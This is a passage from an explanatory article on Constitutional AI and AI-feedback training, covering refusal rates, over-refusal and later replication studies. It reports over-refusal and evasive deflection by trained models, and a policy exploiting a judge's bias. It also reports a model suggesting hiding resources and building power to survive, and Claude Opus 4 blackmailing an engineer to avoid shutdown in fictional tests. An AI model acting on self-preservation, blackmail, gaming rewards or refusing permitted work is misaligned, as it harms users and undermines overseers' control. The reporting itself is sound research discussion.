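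Results on coding requests were also mixed. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The small model Haiku 5.5 improved on both measures. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that in tests it refused 84.3 percent of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6 percent for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9 percent of permitted ones, up from 88.7 percent.

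None of these figures measures the effect of RL-CAI alone. Anthropic trains its current models to follow a constitution, but their behaviour also depends on other training, human feedback and, on claude.ai, the system prompt. The company has changed all of these since 2022.

### Refusals that the model does not make

Low over-refusal rates can also understate how often users have benign requests blocked, because Anthropic measured the rates without the extra safeguards it runs in its products. These include classifiers, separate systems that check conversations and can block a request the assistant would have answered. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers would continue to block some benign requests.

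In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, a set of rules about what to block and what to allow, to include detailed exceptions for benign uses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change cut biology blocks by about 85 percent. The model still could not be used for some work with both peaceful and dangerous applications, such as virology.

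Results for other developers' models show why a refusal rate should be reported with a second measure. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, and separately on 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time. A model that refuses nothing would get a perfect score on a test of benign requests but fail the 15-prompt test completely. The researchers argue that ranking models by refusal rate alone puts them in the wrong order.

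*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that models small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers refused benign requests more often when told they were doing legal work. Invoking legal authority could also increase refusals, though one might expect it to reduce them.

### Partial answers

A model can also avoid a question without refusing it. Anthropic tests for this by having another model check about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. One is dodging questions on sensitive political or social topics, or answering them too cautiously. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5.5 improved on Sonnet 5 in the other seven but not in this one, where it did slightly worse than most of the company's recent models.

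Newer research often grades refusals by degree. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale from a direct answer (1) to a complete shutdown (5). An answer rated 2 may leave out key details, or decline the exact request but offer a useful and safe alternative. A plain refusal with little explanation is a 3, and scolding the user is one sign of a 5. RL-CAI's reply about the grocery store would fit best at 2 and HH RLHF's at 3, while the harshness of an over-trained RL-CAI model partly resembles a 5.

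The same researchers trained models against over-refusal by averaging two rewards on harmless prompts. One came from a general preference model that favours helpful answers, and the other from GPT-5-mini, which judged whether the model had refused. Refusing therefore lowered the model's reward directly, whereas RL-CAI discouraged evasion only through the helpfulness labels and the wording of its principles.

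Partial answers are also risky, because a model that declines a request but keeps talking can end up supplying some of what it declined to give. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did this, mainly in conversations about illegal drugs. In one test, the model refused to name a dose for injection but then gave specific details about how to inject more safely. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic said its grading was deliberately strict. In July 2026, it had noticed a similar tendency in Opus 5, whose answers about reducing harm were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been.

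## How later studies tested AI feedback, and where it is used now

### Human and AI labels on the same answers

RL-CAI and HH RLHF differed in too many ways for the 2022 experiments to show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google pointed out that nobody had compared the two kinds of labels directly, and did so in a paper posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had a language model compare the same pairs, and trained one preference model on each set of labels. They then used each preference model as the reward for training a separate policy, starting both policies from the same model.

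All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. The policies and preference models used the Extra-Small version, and the AI labeller was usually the Large one. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. A fixed prompt for each task replaced the constitution, and the models did not revise their own answers before reinforcement learning. The answers and human labels for both dialogue tasks came from Anthropic's April 2022 dataset.

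Human raters then judged the trained policies. Raters tend to favour longer answers, so the last column estimates what the results would have been if the answers had been equally long.

| Result | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% |
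| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback beats human feedback | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless answers: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |

AI and human feedback worked about equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue, but AI feedback led by 12 points on harmlessness. Raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless on its own, because many answers were too similar in safety to rank. A flat refusal would therefore count as harmless. Lee and colleagues did not measure refusals, so the policy's lead could have come from better answers or from more frequent refusals.

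The human labels were also a weak baseline, because they came from the crowdworkers whom Bai and colleagues later suspected of rewarding evasion. Lee and colleagues tested both preference models on human choices kept out of training. The model trained on AI labels matched 69.7 percent of those choices and the model trained on human labels matched 72.1 percent, yet the model trained on AI labels produced the more harmless policy. This suggests that the human choices were noisy, or that they partly reflected something other than harm. The study shows that AI labels can outperform this set of human labels, but not that they can outperform careful human judgement. Lee and colleagues recommended trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law.

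AI labels were estimated to cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds did not improve summaries further. RL-CAI uses each kind for a different goal, so this result is not evidence against it.

### Order, size and reasoning

Lee and colleagues also found that the order of two summaries could affect which one an AI labeller preferred. When they swapped the order, the largest model chose the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, and the smallest did so in 56 percent. In those cases, the largest usually chose the first position and the smallest the second. To correct for this, they labelled each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if a labeller gives whichever summary comes first a 70 percent chance of being better, each summary averages 50 percent.

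Larger labelling models agreed with people more often on summaries, with agreement rising from 62.7 percent for the smallest model to 78.0 percent for the largest. But a policy trained on the smallest model's labels still beat the baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for one trained on the largest model's labels, and the difference was not significant.

On harmlessness, chain-of-thought reasoning raised agreement from 69.4 to 70.6 percent with a short prompt, but lowered it from 71.6 to 69.2 percent with a detailed prompt and two worked examples. The best result, 72.1 percent, came from the short prompt with two examples and no reasoning. Averaging several chains of thought reduced agreement, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a slight gain. Most of these differences are small enough to be partly due to chance, since each task had only three to four thousand test pairs.

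### Scoring without a preference model

To keep the reward reliable as the policy changes, Lee and colleagues also tried asking a language model to rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. They used the probability of each rating to calculate an average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge gives ratings of 7 and 8 a 50 percent chance each, the score is 7.5. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them as the reward.

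With the same small model as judge, direct scoring beat the baseline on summaries 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the version with a preference model. Raters preferred the direct version in 60 percent of head-to-head comparisons, or 56 percent after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model the policy started from, and the trained policy still beat it 66 percent of the time.

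Direct scoring also has drawbacks. The judge has to run on every answer throughout training, and the policy can learn to directly exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias towards apologies. Lee and colleagues did not try direct scoring on harmlessness, where such exploitation would matter most.

### Training without human helpfulness labels

RL-CAI still needed human labels for helpfulness. In their 2023 follow-up, Kundu and colleagues tested what happens without them. They trained three assistants with 175 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the 2022 models. All three skipped the supervised stage and started from the same helpful model, partway through its RLHF training. They also used the same prompts, so only the preference models differed:

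| Preference model | AI labels | Human helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Regular RL-CAI | 97,706, using the 2022 principles | 97,706 |
| Humanity, with human labels | 97,706, using principles about humanity's good | 97,706 |
| Humanity, AI labels only | 97,706, using principles about humanity's good | None |

Crowdworkers rated an assistant trained with the nine principles about humanity's good, plus human helpfulness labels, about as helpful as regular RL-CAI and nearly as harmless. This was a considerable success for such general instructions, because the preference model was trained on no comparisons chosen to teach it about conventional harms.

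The assistant trained on AI labels alone became steadily less helpful. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, it was as harmless as regular RL-CAI. It then grew evasive, and its harmlessness Elo score fell because crowdworkers again penalised evasion. On the absolute harmfulness scale, which doesn't penalise evasion, it looked like the safest of the three.

The difference shows in the assistants' answers to a prompt about what they would do if others wanted to take something essential to their survival. Regular RL-CAI suggested hiding it, making allies and building power. The humanity assistant trained with human labels said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. The humanity assistant trained without human labels said it was not designed to advise on such questions and recommended asking human experts. Anthropic's 2022 principles, which never mentioned seeking power, had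 therefore not taught regular RL-CAI to avoid such talk. Training on AI labels without human ones had taught the humanity assistant to deflect the question.

Regular RL-CAI also became more harmless without the supervised stage, SL-CAI, which suggests that its reinforcement learning can work on its own. But Kundu and colleagues did not train a matching assistant on human harmlessness labels, so their experiment does not show whether AI labels are better.

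### Is reinforcement learning worth the trouble?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that having a strong model write the training answers is simpler than having it judge them, and often works just as well. Many open models had first learned from answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences supplied by the stronger GPT-4. The second step seemed to help a great deal, but it was also the first time these models had learned from GPT-4, so the gain may have come partly from the stronger model rather than from the use of preferences.

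To separate the two effects, the researchers trained several open models on the same set of instructions. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. GPT-4's feedback usually improved models that had first been trained on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than ten percentage points on a test of instruction following. But training on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better. When GPT-4 wrote the initial answers too, its feedback added little or nothing. The same pattern appeared with Claude in place of GPT-4.

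The test should have favoured AI feedback, since the same model with the same prompt supplied the preferences and judged the final answers. One explanation is that a weak model rarely writes an excellent answer, so comparing its attempts cannot teach it what one looks like. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, in which the weak model's answers typically ranked around the 40th percentile and those of a stronger teacher model around the 80th. Feedback improved the weak model less than training it on the teacher's answers did.

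This objection applies only partly to RL-CAI. Sharma and colleagues tested instruction following, where a strong model's answers are good examples to copy, but not harmlessness. Anthropic also had no stronger model to copy. In the version of RL-CAI with chain of thought, a helpful RLHF model both wrote the revisions for the supervised stage and judged the answers. Although the judge was no stronger than the model that wrote the revisions, reinforcement learning still made the assistant more harmless than SL-CAI. The objection applies more directly to developers who now train small models with feedback from much larger ones.

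### A replication on a small model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both stages of Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest 2022 models. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, then had it critique and revise its answers to red-team prompts using Anthropic's published principles. After training on about 10,000 revised conversations, the model wrote pairs of new answers. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these choices using direct preference optimization (DPO).

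The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent on a red-teaming test. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in the second turn of conversations, where the score dropped by a point. Some answers also ended by repeating the same polite farewell over and over. Zhang traced the repetition to the supervised stage, where many of the model's revisions contained strings of repeated emojis.

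Zhang concluded that small models may struggle to improve themselves, but there are simpler explanations for the losses. Zhang described training only on red-team prompts, whereas Anthropic had mixed in ordinary helpful answers and human helpfulness labels. Filtering out the emojis might also have prevented the repetition. The gain in safety is difficult to interpret too. GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama 3-8B, so the model was not learning only from its own judgement. Zhang also compared the finished model only with the one from before both stages, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from AI feedback.

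### Why a model can learn from its own judgements

*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes an explanation for why a model can recognise a harmful answer but still write one. In this account, models learn a great deal about human values from their training text but make little use of it when they write, because most of that text has nothing to do with values and predicting it rarely requires this knowledge. A principle in the prompt gets the model to use this knowledge when it labels answers, and training on those labels makes the model use it when it writes answers.

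Young's mathematical version represents each answer as a list of numbers, $h$, taken from the model's internal activity. Three directions in that space matter. An answer is safer the further it lies along $v^*$, apart from some random noise. The untrained policy favours answers along $w$, and a judge prompted with a constitution favours answers along $v_c$. If training maximises the judge's reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the best policy is the starting policy multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescaled, where the reward $r$ is $h \cdot v_c$. Taking logarithms gives:

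$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = h(x, y) \cdot \left(w + \frac{v_c}{\tau}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Training therefore adds the constitution's direction to the policy's own. For a small shift, the change in average safety is:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\, (v^*)^{\top} \Sigma\, v_c$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how the starting policy's answers vary. If they vary equally in every direction, AI feedback improves safety whenever the angle between $v_c$ and $v^*$ is less than 90 degrees.

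Young's example has two dimensions, the first of which is safety. The policy starts at (0.1, 0.995), with little weight on safety, and the constitution points along (0.95, 0.31). With $\tau = 1$, adding the two vectors and rescaling the result to length 1 raises the safety component from 0.1 to 0.63. A bad constitution pointing along (−0.8, 0.6) would instead lower it to −0.40.

The model also implies a limit on what a judge can achieve when choosing the safer of two answers. If what the judge knows has a correlation of $\rho$ with their true safety, it achieves on average only a fraction $\rho$ of the improvement that a perfect judge would. Young expects larger models to have a higher $\rho$. This fits the finding that larger labellers agree with people more often, although Lee and colleagues tested this only on summaries.

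The theory predicts that AI feedback cannot teach values that the training text barely covers, such as the norms of a little-documented culture or a dilemma that arose later. It also predicts that AI feedback will struggle with qualities that are best in moderation, such as assertiveness, because neither more nor less of them is always better. The harshness of over-trained RL-CAI models may be an example, since some firmness is useful. Young also warns that an innocent-sounding principle about "not being preachy" could make a model less safe, and recommends testing constitutions by their effects. Bai and colleagues had used similar wording and thought it helped, but their wording also asked for the less harmful answer.

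Young offers no new experiments, and the argument depends on assuming that a principle about harm points the judge close to true safety, which is most of what needs explaining. The formula for small shifts also fits RL-CAI poorly, because Anthropic's KL coefficient of 0.001 would add 1,000 times $v_c$ if training ran to its optimum. The safety of the actual policy therefore depended heavily on when training stopped. The theory is best taken as a plausible account of why AI feedback can work at all.

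### How the technique spread

Lee and colleagues credit the 2022 Constitutional AI paper as the first to explore RLAIF. By early 2024, Sharma and colleagues described RLAIF as a popular way to improve instruction following. They cite UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of AI feedback, and open models such as Tulu 2 that combined supervised training with preference training. Datasets like UltraFeedback let developers train on AI preferences without collecting their own. They also extended AI feedback to instruction following, which is close to the helpfulness judgments that Anthropic had left to people.

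Other researchers have used a model's judgement as the reward itself, as in Lee and colleagues' direct scoring and the 2026 work on competing rewards. A developer can extend this idea with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. Like a constitution, a rubric puts the standard for the reward into words, but it can be specific to one task, and the judge can score a single answer without comparing it with another. The similarity alone does not show that rubric rewards came from RL-CAI, since people have long used rubrics for grading.

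### What Anthropic does with its constitution today

Anthropic's constitution, once a short list of instructions for an AI judge, now describes in detail the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process" and directly shapes how Claude behaves.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of that role in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from acting badly as an agent in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter version of the report, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test.

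One of their methods trains the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. This reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In RL-CAI, by contrast, the policy never received the principles.

Another method is closer to the original supervised stage. Claude writes answers to people facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrites each one to fit the relevant section of the constitution, and the researchers train a model on the results. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1 percent of the tests after training on these conversations, compared with 19 percent without the rewriting step. Kutasov and colleagues say they have applied the techniques in their report to every production model since Opus 4.5.

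Anthropic's current training includes reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through it. But neither version of the report describes a feedback model choosing between answers according to the constitution, as in RL-CAI. Most of the alignment data for Claude 4 was what Anthropic calls standard chat-based RLHF data. AI preference labels plausibly still contribute to Claude's reward, but these accounts do not establish that they do.

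The reward remains a weak point. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from their RLHF training to select good examples of Claude resisting temptation. It worked even worse than a language model prompted to check whether Claude had behaved badly, and they thought the preference model was poor at judging how an agent should act in such situations. They list making rewards consistent with the constitution as one of the unsolved problems.
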